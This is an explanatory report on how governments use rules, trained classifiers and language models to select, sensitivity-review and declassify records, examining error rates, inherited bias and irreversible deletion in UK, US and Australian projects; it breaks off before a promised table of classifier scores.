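# Machine classification of government and community records: bias, hidden reasoning and exposure of personal data

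## What is being classified, and why governments use machines for it

A record is information in any format, such as a letter, email, spreadsheet or photograph, that a public body or a community keeps as evidence of what it did. Archives cannot keep every government record or open every record they keep to the public, so somebody has to decide which records to keep, which to open, and which subject each belongs under, such as fisheries or tax. Staff used to do all of this by reading the records. Departments and archives now give part of the work to software. In machine classification, a program assigns a record to a category.

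Machine classification carries three risks. A program that copies past decisions can repeat their bias across millions of records. An archivist who cannot see why a program chose a category cannot defend or correct the choice. And software that searches and indexes old files can expose the names, illnesses and addresses of people who never expected anyone to find this information.

In government, "classification" also has an older meaning. Officials classify a document when they give it a secrecy marking such as "Secret". The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governs the practice in the United States, uses the word in this sense. The marking is called a security classification, and removing it is called declassification. Both meanings apply at the US State Department, which now uses machines to classify cables that its diplomats gave security classifications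 25 years ago.

Some of the material consists of community records, which a community made itself or which a government holds about it. Examples include the minutes of a Māori trust and the files that a colonial land office kept on the same families. Officials wrote and titled the land office's files, so a program trained on them learns the officials' categories.

### From inbox to reading room

Suppose an official in a British ministry emailed an embassy in 2006 about a trade dispute and named a local businessman who had passed on information. The email first needs a retention schedule, the rule that sets how long a department keeps a type of record and what it does with the record afterwards ("keep for seven years, then destroy"). New Zealand calls this a disposal authority. In 2006 the official would have had to move the email into the ministry's records system by hand, and many officials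 never did. *Better Information for Better Government* (2017), the British Cabinet Office's account of what went wrong, describes staff saving information in their own way, in inboxes and on personal and shared drives.

*AI Insights*, a UK government guide updated in November 2025, describes an automated process at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero that puts a retention label on each new SharePoint site (a team's online workspace). Every file in the site inherits the label, so the department can set how long a file is kept before anyone writes it. The process applies a rule that a person wrote, regardless of what each file contains. Microsoft's Focused Inbox goes further by using a model to rate individual messages and moving those rated as trivial to a second tab. The guide raises the possibility of keeping that tab for a shorter time than the rest of the account. A supplier's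 model, built to tidy inboxes, would then reduce how long some public records are kept.

The next step is selection, which archivists also call appraisal. It means deciding which records have lasting value and go to an archive. The government recommends reviewing records five to ten years after their creation and again before the twentieth year. *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, a paper from the UK's National Archives by Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues, puts the share of paper records that departments selected in past transfers at between 2% and 5%. Departments should destroy most of the rest. A Cabinet Office tool already marks files for deletion at this stage by scoring their words and phrases.

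American agencies instead keep the whole email accounts of senior officials, an approach called Capstone. In December 2024 the State Department was still working out how to treat officials in acting posts and had so far kept all its emails, according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024).

If the ministry selects the 2006 email, somebody must check it for information that the government has to withhold. This check is called sensitivity review, and each legal ground for withholding information is called an exemption. The businessman's name might fall under one exemption and the ambassador's opinion of the host government under another. In 2014, Gollins, McDonald and colleagues pointed out in *On Using Information Retrieval for the Selection and Sensitivity Review* that sensitivity depends not only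 on topic but also on who said what to whom, and in which circumstances. Naming an informant in a conflict can endanger a family, and a record that does so can be closed for up to 120 years. If the email contains another department's information, that department has to review it too.

Software mostly makes suggestions here. FCDO Services, an agency of the British foreign ministry, runs a program that marks passages that may be sensitive and names the relevant exemption. But at the US State Department, a program now sorts many old cables without a person reading each one.

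The ministry then transfers the email to The National Archives or another approved place, as an open or closed record, and archivists index it so that readers can find it. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) surveys the software for this step, including programs that supply subject terms, link related records and find the names of people and places in a text (named entity recognition). Once the archive opens the email, software also affects who comes across it. Archives are experimenting with language models that retrieve records and answer a reader's question from them, so the reader may see a summary before any record.

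### Volume and deadlines

Nobody has counted the British government's digital records. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues report an informal estimate from the 2017 Cabinet Office project of 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents, totalling five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), with around 9 billion more documents each year. The estimate is rough but believable, since the Cabinet Office found single departments holding over 100 terabytes, which it equated to a billion emails. The National Archives' entire collection of born-digital records, excluding archived websites, was about 31 terabytes in 2020. In Australia, Public Record Office Victoria describes a backlog of 28 petabytes of state government email on 67,000 tapes. That total isn't comparable with the British one, because routine backups copy the same mailbox repeatedly.

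People cannot read records on this scale. The Cabinet Office's *Conquering the Digital Heap* (2023) estimates that one person would need 59 years to read a single store of 11 million files. Even that is optimistic, because it would mean reading more than 800 files every working day, or about one every half-minute.

Government records are hard to manage partly because of their volume and partly because they are poorly organised. In the paper era, clerks filed each letter as part of their daily work. Email ended much of that filing and added meeting requests, out-of-office replies and junk. Sir Alex Allan's 2015 *Digital Records Review* for the government found that almost all departments had a mass of badly organised data on shared drives. Classifiers are used partly to make up for the missing filing, but they have to work without the context that good file titles would have given.

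In 2017 the Cabinet Office considered whether departments could keep everything and rejected the idea, mainly on legal grounds. Data protection law forbids holding personal data for longer than necessary, and under the Public Records Act departments are expected to delete what they do not select. Someone would still have to review all the records for sensitivity before release.

The backlog is urgent because the Public Records Act gives British departments 20 years, formerly 30, to transfer records of historical value. Government offices had generally gone digital by the mid-2000s, so the records now reaching the limit are among the first from fully digital offices. When Kuppili Venkata and colleagues wrote, the records falling due dated from the late 1990s, and most departments could still select records by hand.

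In the United States, classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless the agency already has approval to exempt specific information in one of nine categories. The Information Security Oversight Office restated this rule in an August notice (ISOO, 2026). An agency that falls behind on review may lose protection for secrets it meant to keep. In *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), who work on the State Department's models, describe an unfinished year of cable review as a national security risk.

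The State Department's queue of records awaiting declassification review is growing fast. About 100,000 cables, the formal messages between Washington and posts abroad, needed review each year when the department reached those from the late 1990s, the official Eric Stein said at the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, wrote in *Perspectives on History* (2023) that the number must exceed 650,000 a year by 2030. Classified emails will add to the queue. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* (2023) reported that the department's chief data scientist, Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, put the number from 2018 alone at 12 million. Those emails are due for review in 2043. These forecasts are more reliable than most because the records already exist and become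 due for review as they age.

The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) describes human review of this volume as unsustainable. The slides come from officials promoting their own project, but the figures support the claim. Charlston put the reviewers' maximum at eight million pages a year, a little over one terabyte. The Obama presidential library alone holds 250 terabytes of digital records, though only some of those need the department's review.

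### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest way to automate the sorting is to write rules by hand. A rule might mark a file as sensitive if it contains the phrase "disciplinary hearing", or as worthless if it is empty. Rules work well for anything with a fixed format, such as a bank account number or an email address. The Cabinet Office's list of telling words is one such rule set. Anyone who can read the rules can trace a result to the rule that produced it. But rules cover only what their writers thought of, and they go out of date as office vocabulary changes.

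Staff train a classifier on records that people have already labelled with a category, such as "keep permanently" or "destroy after seven years". The software turns each record into features, usually counts of words and short phrases, and gives each feature a weight. It adjusts the weights until the weighted sums of the features reproduce the labels with as few mistakes as possible. Staff then test the classifier on labelled records that they kept out of the training.

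One common version, logistic regression, adds the weights of the words in a record to a starting value. It converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose training on old sensitivity reviews gave a starting value of −3, and weights of +2.5 for "informant", +1 for "source" and −1.5 for "canteen". An email with the words "informant" and "source" has a total of 0.5 and scores 0.62 for "sensitive". An email with only "canteen" has a total of −4.5 and scores 0.01. The sum doesn't represent what an informant is or why naming one could matter.

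The method can therefore be no better than its labels, and a label is not always a considered judgement. In the National Archives' own test data, files had inherited their labels from their folders, so nobody had judged them one by one. If old decisions were careless or prejudiced, they are still used in training as correct answers. The method is attractive because it lets staff automate a judgement they make every day but could never write down as rules.

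Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on a vast amount of general text before any archive uses it. Staff describe the categories in ordinary language, supply the record and ask which category fits. They don't need thousands of labelled examples to begin, but they still need some to check the answers. Unlike a word count, the model can consider a whole passage. It can also invent things, a fault known as hallucination. Any reason it gives for an answer is also generated text, not a log of the calculation that produced the answer.

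Departments can combine the methods. John Sheridan of The National Archives, interviewed for *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), expects filtering in stages. Simple tools would detect file types and pick out names, trained classifiers and language models would work on what remained, and experts would read the most valuable material.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Rules, classifiers and language models all make mistakes. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of all records that end up in the right category, but it is a poor guide to those mistakes. Precision is the share of the records a model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the records belonging in a category that the model found. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are sensitive. A model that labels every record as not sensitive would be 98% accurate, but its recall for sensitive records would be zero.

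| Program | Records sent to a reviewer as sensitive | Truly sensitive among them | Sensitive records missed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98.0% | undefined | 0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.80 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 97.0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Same classifier, threshold 0.95 | 150 | 19 | 1 | 86.8% | 12.7% | 95% |

The program in the top row labels every record harmless. It is right about 980 of them, so its accuracy is 98%, but it finds no sensitive records. When the category that matters is rare, accuracy mostly measures how common the other category is.

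The lower rows show one classifier at two confidence thresholds. A confidence threshold is the score above which staff accept a model's decision without reading the record. At 0.80, the classifier clears any record that it scores as at least 80% likely to be harmless, and it wrongly clears five sensitive records. At 0.95 it wrongly clears only one, but reviewers have to read 150 records instead of 40. The higher threshold is safer for the public body, even though accuracy is ten points lower.

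Whether false positives or false negatives are worse depends on what the software is looking for. In *AI Insights*, the British government suggests that software looking for worthless files might keep false positives, valuable records wrongly marked as worthless, below 1%. It would tolerate perhaps 5% of false negatives, worthless files that are kept. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues regard false negatives as the dangerous kind, because the National Archives' team was looking for records to keep, and a false negative there is a valuable record lost. Both sources therefore treat losing a valuable record as the worse mistake. Even at a 1% error rate, a department that deletes a million files destroys 10,000 that it should have kept.

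## Deciding which records to keep and which to destroy

Wrongly destroying a record is harder to correct than any mistake at a later step, because nobody can restore a record after permanent deletion. If a reviewer wrongly closes a record, a reader can request it under freedom of information law and a second reviewer can open it. An archivist can replace a wrong index term, and a department that keeps a worthless file can delete it at the next review. Wrongful destruction is also harder to notice, because a historian who never knew of a record will not report it missing. Staff therefore come across the worthless files that the software kept, but not the valuable records it deleted.

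A selection classifier can use retention schedules as its labels. It predicts a schedule for each new file, and a second step converts that schedule into a decision to keep or destroy the file, since some schedules require permanent preservation and the rest require eventual destruction. The classifier therefore selects files that resemble the ones records managers decided to keep, without using a definition of historical value.

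### The National Archives' trial

The UK's National Archives tested the method in a trial called AI for Selection, which Kuppili Venkata and colleagues describe. A consultant chose five commercial products, and each supplier had up to eight weeks to sort the same files. The National Archives names the products as Adlib Elevate, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Iron Mountain's InSight and RecordPoint's Records365. The archive's data scientists built a sixth tool from free software as a benchmark.

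The files came from the archive's own records system. Staff removed anything too sensitive to share with outside companies, which left 118,677 labelled files. These had 20 retention schedules, four of which meant permanent preservation. The archive had written its schedules mainly for text, so the team excluded images and other media and used 95,402 text documents, including emails and spreadsheets.

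The labels came from folders, so a lunch menu filed with board papers would have counted as a record to keep permanently, in both the training and test data. If a classifier correctly rejected the menu, the test would have counted that as an error.

The archive's tidy filing also made the task too easy. A simple program reached 93.4% accuracy using only details such as folder, file type and size. Few departments' shared drives are this well organised, so the team told the suppliers to use only the contents of each document.

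The team tested the in-house tool on 18,767 documents held out of training, of which 4,296 were worth keeping. The team compared logistic regression with Naive Bayes, an older method that treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. The document counts below follow from the published precision and recall, and the top row shows the results for a program that destroys everything.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision for "keep" | Recall for "keep" | Valuable documents lost | Other documents kept by mistake |
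|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy everything | 77% | undefined | 0% | 4,296 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 84% | 98% | 30% | about 3,000 | about 30 |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 93% | 90% | about 430 | about 290 |

Naive Bayes found 30% of the 4,296 valuable documents and would have sent the other 3,000 or so for destruction. Its accuracy was 84%, only seven points higher than if it had marked every document for destruction. The method assumes that words occur independently, which is a poor fit for office documents. "Board" and "minutes" tend to appear together, and Naive Bayes counts them as two pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Logistic regression adjusts the weights of such words together, and it would have sent about 430 valuable documents for destruction.

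At 90% recall, a classifier loses one valuable document in ten. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues had no figures for human selectors, so they could not say whether this was better or worse than what people do.

Also, about 23% of the test documents were worth keeping, compared with the usual 2% to 5% of paper records. If logistic regression made mistakes at the same rates as in the trial in a department with 100,000 files, 4% of them valuable, it would find 3,600 of the 4,000 valuable files but also keep about 1,900 worthless ones. Precision would fall from 93% to about 65%.

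A department could lose fewer valuable files by lowering the threshold for keeping them, but it would then send more files to the archive. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues give the example of a system that archives 20% of a department's documents instead of 5%. The archive would have to store and catalogue the extra documents, and readers would have to search through them.

The in-house logistic regression beat all the commercial products. The three best tools in the trial all had precision above 90%, but only one had recall above 90%. The highest and lowest recall were 31 points apart. But the comparison was uneven, because some suppliers trained on far fewer files than others. One product that did badly had used only 6% of the data, since staff had to label its examples by hand, while the in-house tool had used 96%. A department with 100,000 unsorted files could perhaps label a few thousand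 of them, and would hardly need the software if it could label most of them, so the weaker result may be closer to what it would get.

The team also had 50,697 unlabelled files from a shared drive that staff used for website content. A program that the team ran on these files marked 32 documents for one of the permanent categories, and staff who inspected them agreed with every choice. This is good evidence of the program's precision but not of its recall, because staff did not look for valuable files among the thousands that the program rejected.

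All the tools assessed each document on its own. An archivist would also consider the folder or series it came from, because the surrounding papers can make a short note important. The National Archives concluded that commercial tools could help with selection but could not replace records managers.

### Rare categories and old ideas of value

A model with 90% recall overall can still lose every record in a small category. Retention category 06 was one of four categories for permanent preservation, but the trial's data contained hardly any files in it. Training reduces the total number of mistakes, and missing a category of ten files adds only ten. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues warned that the model might therefore never predict category 06 and might mark all the documents in it for destruction. If ten of the 4,296 valuable test documents were in category 06, losing all ten would lower overall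 recall by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

A rare category of records can still be important. For example, a department may face one public inquiry in ten years while holding thousands of routine meetings.

The team tried the usual remedy of showing the model more of the rare files or fewer of the common ones, but it made hardly any difference. Clustering, which groups similar documents without using labels, missed the rare categories altogether. Removing duplicates stopped copies of one document from appearing in both the training and test sets and inflating the score, but it also made the problem worse by leaving fewer examples in categories that already had few.

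In the NSW State Archives' *External Pilot*, an Australian trial of the same kind, a single category dominated the files. One of its tests included only categories with at least 200 files, so the result gives no information about smaller ones. The British suppliers did report results for each category, which a records manager needs to find out whether a small category has disappeared.

More training examples would not help if the labels reflect a view of history that archivists have since abandoned. In the 1950s the Grigg committee, which advised the British government on its records, said that departments should not preserve records for their genealogical or biographical value, partly because it worried about the space they would take up. For some collections, departments then kept only samples, and Kuppili Venkata and colleagues note that these often contained a great deal of unintended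 bias. Family history has since become very popular, and archivists have changed their minds about such records, notably the National Health Service Central Register.

A classifier trained on selections from the Grigg period would probably associate names, birth dates and home addresses with destruction. It would apply this association to every file it processed, although nobody had written it down as a rule. The records lost would mainly be those of patients and claimants, because policymakers' files would resemble the ones that departments had always kept.

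One product in the trial could give recent decisions more weight than old ones. This should help where newer labels reflect newer ideas about which records are worth keeping. But it cannot supply examples of records that departments destroyed under the old policy, because those are missing from the training data.

### The Cabinet Office's word lists

The National Archives' trial destroyed no records, but the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, has used software to choose files for permanent deletion. Its problem began when it shut down an old computer system called Apollo and was left with 11 million files in 170 formats, as the journalist Trendall reported in *Cabinet Office taps data analytics firm for ‘spring clean’* (2023).

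The Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review*, its entry in a public register of government algorithms, explains why the department decided against machine learning. It had too few labelled files to train a classifier. Clustering could have grouped the files, but without showing which groups to keep. The team also lacked the skills and could not hire. It wrote rules instead, using search software from the Belfast company Automated Intelligence.

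Staff first delete obviously worthless folders and unwanted file formats. The tool then searches the remaining files for words and phrases on a list called the Lexicon. David Canning, who led the project, and Jaillant give examples in *AI to review government records* (2025). "Submission", "bilateral" and "inquiry" suggest that a file has value, while "annual leave", "Christmas card" and "blah blah" suggest that it has none.

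The team built the list largely from what staff knew about civil service language, and tested words by searching for them and checking the results. "Putin" worked without change. "Brown" matched too many people, so the team replaced it with "Gordon Brown". Staff timesheets came up as valuable because they were full of names. The team added a third group of terms, with greater weight, to deal with files that contained both kinds of word.

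The search engine scores each file on the words it finds. A word adds more to the score if it appears often in the file, if few other files in the collection contain it, and if the text is short, as a file name is. Search engineers call the second factor inverse document frequency. In its simplest form, it is the natural logarithm of the total number of files divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million files, a word found in all of them scores 0, and one found in 1,000 scores about 6.9. Because the same memo can score differently in another collection, and because office language changes, staff adjust the list and the cut-off score for each new collection.

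The tool also needs more evidence to delete some types of file than others. In types such as PDF, where the department usually finds at least 15% of files valuable, the tool recommends deletion only if it finds a word that suggests rubbish and none that suggests value. In types where at most 1% are valuable, such as web pages, it recommends deletion if it finds no word that suggests value. If the tool cannot read a file's contents, it uses the file name and folder path. For example, the department says the tool would mark a PDF titled "RE inv: August workshop" for deletion. The tool always keeps .pst files, which store Outlook mailboxes.

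The department has published these rules, so outsiders can see which subjects they favour. Many of the sample words concern ministers, foreign leaders and diplomacy. A web page on a subject that nobody thought to put in the Lexicon would be destroyed because it lacked the right words. The department avoided training on old labels, but its rules still have the bias that comes with them, because staff chose the words from the kinds of record they already considered important.

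The department approved the Lexicon on 30 June 2022 and deleted 1,663,180 files on 22 July. By the time it published its register entry, it had reviewed 5.1 million files with the tool. A person has to authorise each round of deletions. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that no appeal is possible, because nobody can recover the deleted files. It keeps a list of them, together with the search code and the Lexicon, and could use these to explain a deletion to someone who asks for a missing file.

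Accounts of the tool's later use differ. In February 2023, Trendall reported that another 4.9 million files were waiting and that the department expected about 350,000 more each year. The register entry, about a year later, gives about 300,000 files for 2023–24 and then 30,000 to 80,000 a year. According to *AI for accountability*, published by UKRI, which funded Jaillant's work, the tool can review more than 11 million records in a single cycle, and other major departments have adopted it. Eleven million is the size of the whole Apollo collection and more than double the 5.1 million in the register. Staff may have deleted the rest by folder and format before the tool ran.

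UKRI also credits the tool with avoiding £2.2 million in costs, the amount needed to employ 59 reviewers for a year, but Canning and Jaillant admit that hiring them was never feasible. Their more realistic estimate is that running the tool, including staff, costs almost £200,000 a year less than manual review.

The deletions are small compared with the department's total holdings. UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal* reports 634 million digital objects in 2021–22, twice as many as three years earlier, and 630 million the year after. The July 2022 deletion removed about a quarter of 1% of the total. Email makes up around three-quarters of the department's data by volume, and when Canning and Jaillant wrote, the team had not yet dealt with the archived mailboxes.

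### Whether the tool is more accurate than people

Canning told a conference that the algorithm had outperformed people "by a considerable margin", UKAuthority reported. In the register, the Cabinet Office calls automation "consistently more accurate than humans", a phrase PublicTechnology used as a headline. According to the register entry, human error is about 1% and the tool's is probably less than 0.6%.

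Canning and Jaillant explain that, to get such figures, the team sampled 1,000 files by taking every 11,800th file from a collection of 11.8 million. Reviewers decided whether to keep each file and recorded their reasons. The team later judged 1% of these decisions wrong. In a similar sample of 1,000 files assessed by the tool, it judged 0.4% of the tool's decisions wrong.

The people made ten mistakes and the tool made four. If the two were equally accurate, about 18% of such tests would still show a gap at least this large by chance, in one direction or the other. The tool may well be better, but this test was too small to show it.

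The team also assessed its own work. The National Archives reviewed the method, but Cabinet Office staff decided which answers were correct. Canning and Jaillant describe no attempt to hide from these staff whether a decision came from a person or the tool. Judgements of historical value are often debatable, so the choice of assessor could easily matter when the difference is only six files.

A bigger problem is that the 0.4% is a share of all the files, most of which are probably worthless. Canning and Jaillant define wrongful deletion more strictly, as the share of *valuable* files that the tool recommends for deletion. If 50 of the 1,000 files were valuable, and all four mistakes were valuable files marked for deletion, the tool would have lost 8% of the valuable files. It would have lost none if the four mistakes were instead worthless files that it kept. The published error rate would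 be 0.4% in both cases, because it combines the two kinds of mistake.

The same ambiguity affects the department's safety limit. In one part of the register entry, the tool may wrongly mark for deletion no more than 1% of the files *reviewed*. In the imagined sample, that would allow it to mark ten of the 50 valuable files, or 20%, for deletion.

"Consistently" is also too strong a word for one comparison on one collection. The department could not compare the tool with its own past practice either. Before the tool, staff had reviewed only paper in this way, and they often kept no record of why they destroyed it, so the Cabinet Office describes the earlier error rate as unknown.

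The department still had good reason to use the tool. It could neither read 11 million files nor lawfully keep them all, so software that does about as well as people would be a large improvement. The Cabinet Office has published evidence of a low overall error rate, but it has not shown how many valuable records the tool loses.

### Email and language models

In 2020 the Illinois state archives and the University of Illinois applied software to 5.3 million emails from senior officials in the governor's office. The software, Ringtail, is of the kind lawyers use to sort documents for court cases. According to Route Fifty's *Machine Learning Digs Into States’ Archives*, the project reviewed about 30,000 documents, less than 0.6% of the total. From these it predicted that nearly 60% of the emails, or about three million, did not need archiving and that under 2% contained sensitive information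 that staff would have to redact. The 60% figure estimates how many emails the archive could discard, but doesn't show whether the software would pick the right ones.

British officials are now trying language models on the same problem. The Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) describes the first phase of Project Kestrel. Real inboxes were too sensitive to experiment on, so the team built a generator called Tiger Heron, which uses language models to write realistic test emails. A second program, Cuckoo, groups emails with similar content and displays the groups, so that a records manager, who still decides what to keep, can look at a whole group instead of opening every message.

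Kestrel is a prototype, and the Government Digital Service gives no error rates for it. Clustering missed the rare categories in the National Archives' trial, and Cuckoo also works by clustering, so there is reason to be cautious about how Kestrel would do on a real mailbox. Invented emails may not reveal this weakness, because a language model asked for typical office email is likely to produce fewer unusual messages than 15 years of real correspondence would contain.

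Another experiment, at the National Archives, uses a language model to tag each email with a topic, such as "rural school funding". Software then analyses who wrote to whom, and when, to work out who made the decisions on that topic. Canning and Jaillant suggest that a department could use this to find the key people and their relevant emails. This would suit an archive that wants to document decisions, but it would be less useful for finding junior officials whose objections were ignored.

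UK government guidance treats most such uses as ideas to test. In November 2025 *AI Insights* reported no known mature use in UK government of Microsoft's trainable classifiers for labelling files. The guide suggests that AI could rank whole sites and email accounts by importance. A department might then keep the top 10% to 20% for a long time and the bottom 40% to 50% only briefly. A language model could also summarise a shared folder with an uninformative title to help a records manager decide whether to keep it.

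The guide suggests keeping a daily summary of an official's chat messages and routinely deleting many of the messages. This would remove a lot of personal conversation from government systems. But language models leave things out of summaries and sometimes invent details, and once the messages are deleted, nobody can check the summary against them.

*AI Insights* recommends thorough testing before any department relies on summaries for its decisions. Many departments would struggle to do such testing. The National Archives' *Digital ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025) reports that most departments' records teams lacked digital skills and had no influence over the funding to acquire them.

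## Deciding what is too sensitive to release

A record's words usually show its topic, but they are a much weaker guide to whether it is safe to release. A classifier can find documents on fisheries by looking for words like "quotas" and "trawlers", but sensitive documents share no such vocabulary.

The sentence "We met Mr Haddad on Tuesday and he was very helpful" is harmless in a trade official's note about a furniture fair. In an embassy's report on an armed group, it could identify an informant, and the department would have to withhold it to protect him. A program that counts words receives the same input both times. To tell the two apart, it would need the rest of the document, the sender and recipient, and some idea of what the armed group does to informants.

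Gollins and colleagues point out that reviewers usually cannot say in advance what will make a record sensitive. Reviewers know that the law protects personal privacy, but not what the private fact will look like. Harmless statements can also become revealing in combination. If one record calls an informant "the pharmacist" and another names the village, a reader with an old telephone directory can identify him. A classifier that assesses each document on its own will miss this.

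Whether a record is too sensitive to release also depends on the date. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) gives the example of Brexit. Old comments by British officials became more sensitive once the United Kingdom had to negotiate its departure from the European Union. Records can also become less sensitive over time. American agencies may withhold officials' advice under the deliberative process privilege, but only for 25 years. A classifier trained on decisions from 2010 learns what reviewers considered sensitive then, which may differ from what is sensitive now.

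### The Glasgow classifiers

Researchers at the University of Glasgow were among the first to train classifiers on government documents containing real sensitive information. Their collection has 3,801 British government documents, of which 502 (13.2%) contain sensitive information (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021, *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*). The labels cover two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, international relations and personal information. Gollins and colleagues had found that privacy was the most common problem in many departments, but that damage to foreign relations or national security was often the greater risk.

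The first classifier, in 2014, was a support vector machine. Like logistic regression, it gives each word a weight, and it sets the weights to leave the widest gap between the two categories. Word counts alone seemed inadequate, so the team spent the next few years adding other features, which *SARA* (McKechnie and McDonald, 2024) summarises. One was a risk score for the countries a document mentions, since a frank remark about one government can do more damage than the same remark about another.

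Another feature was grammar. Software labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the classifier counts the sequences. "The minister privately told us" and "The ambassador quietly warned them" share only the word "the", but their parts of speech follow the same order. A classifier can learn that this pattern, somebody passing on what somebody else said, often appears in sensitive documents. The team also used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, so a classifier that has learned to react to "informant" can also react to "source". *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) traces the work up to 2021, when the Glasgow group added information about how the people and organisations in a text are related.

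All these features are meant to give the software some of the context a reviewer uses, and McKechnie and McDonald report that grammar and word meanings improved the results. A program that cleared every document would already be 86.8% accurate on this collection.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests, because the collection contains real secrets and the Glasgow team cannot freely share it. Researchers elsewhere have had to use substitutes, such as a set of 1,702 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Students sorted the emails into categories, and the 211 personal ones stand in for sensitive records. However, personal emails such as wedding invitations are a poor substitute for government secrets such as a diplomat's conversation with an informant.

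The Glasgow team later trained the classifier on new decisions instead of old ones. The classifier sorts a batch of documents, then a reviewer reads them and records which passages are sensitive and why. The classifier learns from those judgements before it sorts the next batch. This partly solves the problem of dates, because the labels are current and come from the collection under review. The team also found that reviewers could make accurate decisions more quickly when they saw the classifier's predictions.

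### Nearly a million diplomatic cables

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*. They used nearly a million US State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 that the government has since released. Officials had marked each cable "secret", "confidential", "limited official use" or "unclassified". The team tried to predict these markings from the cable's text and from details that existed before it was sent, such as the sender, the recipient, the subject line and the department's keywords. They tested 12 kinds of classifier and combined the best seven.

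The words of the message were the most useful single feature, but sender and recipient were also useful. Those two alone were enough to find 95% of the cables with any marking above "unclassified", although a third of the cables found this way were false positives. The posts with the highest shares of secret cables included the teams negotiating arms treaties with the Soviet Union and the embassies in Cairo and Tel Aviv. Almost 15% of cables about Middle Eastern countries were secret, compared with just over 2% of those about Latin America. Under 1% of cables with the keywords "music" or "meats" were secret. The month and year of a cable did not help, and the overall level of secrecy hardly changed when Jimmy Carter became president, despite his promise of an open foreign policy.

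Using all the features, the software found 90% of the classified cables with under 11% false positives, apparently counted as a share of the cables it picked out. It did better when the team left out the "limited official use" marking, which had no clear definition.

The software predicted well how an official in 1975 would have classified a cable, but these results are much weaker evidence of which cables are safe to release now. The government had already released every cable whose text the team used. If archivists had let the software decide, it would have withheld about 90% of the classified cables that the government released.

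The training data also lacked some of the most sensitive material. The government was still withholding the text of 410,539 cables, and the text of another 128,026 was missing from the database. Of the secret cables, 22% were missing, compared with 6.5% of unclassified and limited-use ones.

Souza and colleagues looked at the unclassified cables that the software had rated most likely to be classified, and found hundreds with the wrong label. The database listed a report on Japanese unease about American nuclear inspections as unclassified, although its text showed that it was confidential. Some cables had arrived in Washington as secret and been forwarded to another post as unclassified. One unclassified cable repeated what a confidential informant had said about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. People with security clearances told the team that this information would have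 been highly sensitive at the time. The software also missed cables that were sensitive for reasons outside the text, such as an ordinary travel booking for someone on a delicate mission.

Inconsistent labels like these limit how well any classifier trained on them can perform. The United States had been creating official secrets for 75 years, but Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on how often officials agree about what should be secret.

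Labels can cause the opposite problem if they leak into the text. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used cables published by WikiLeaks, some of which carry markers such as "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph. Logistic regression scored 99% on the raw cables but only 86% on a set of 16,000 from which the team had removed the markers. The two sets contained different selections of cables, so the markers may not explain the whole gap, but a program can use them to classify a cable without learning anything about its content. Any high score on classified documents is therefore suspect unless the researchers say how they removed the markings.

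The best model on the cleaned set was BERT, an early and fairly small language model, with 89% accuracy. It found 87% of the sensitive cables, and 92% of the cables it marked as sensitive were. But just over half the cables in the set were sensitive. If BERT made mistakes at the same rates in a collection like Glasgow's, where 13% of documents are sensitive, only about 62% of the documents it marked as sensitive would be.

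### How far two lawyers agreed

Baron and colleagues measured how much reviewers disagreed when applying the deliberative process privilege, which is part of Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The privilege covers opinions and advice that officials wrote before a decision, so that they can be frank with each other, but it doesn't cover plain facts. Two lawyers with FOIA expertise independently reviewed the same 447 paragraphs from the files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, who were lawyers in the Clinton White House.

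| | Second lawyer: exempt | Second lawyer: not exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: exempt | 160 | 6 | 166 |
| First lawyer: not exempt | 69 | 212 | 281 |
| Total | 229 | 218 | 447 |

The two lawyers agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83.2%. If they had marked paragraphs at random, each choosing "exempt" as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on 49.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible: (0.832 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) = 0.67. Statisticians usually call this "substantial" agreement. Even so, the second lawyer would have withheld 38% more paragraphs than the first.

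Many of the disputed paragraphs were in talking points, the notes that staff prepare for an official's public appearance. American courts have not settled whether the privilege covers these, and in 2018 two federal judges took opposite views. The two lawyers then met and agreed on every paragraph, mainly because the first lawyer changed 58 paragraphs from "not exempt" to "exempt". The agreed labels are therefore more cautious than the first lawyer's, but not clearly more correct.

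Baron and colleagues then trained several classifiers on the lawyers' labels and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall in a single figure and is low if either is low. The right-hand column below shows the F1 a program would get by calling every paragraph exempt.

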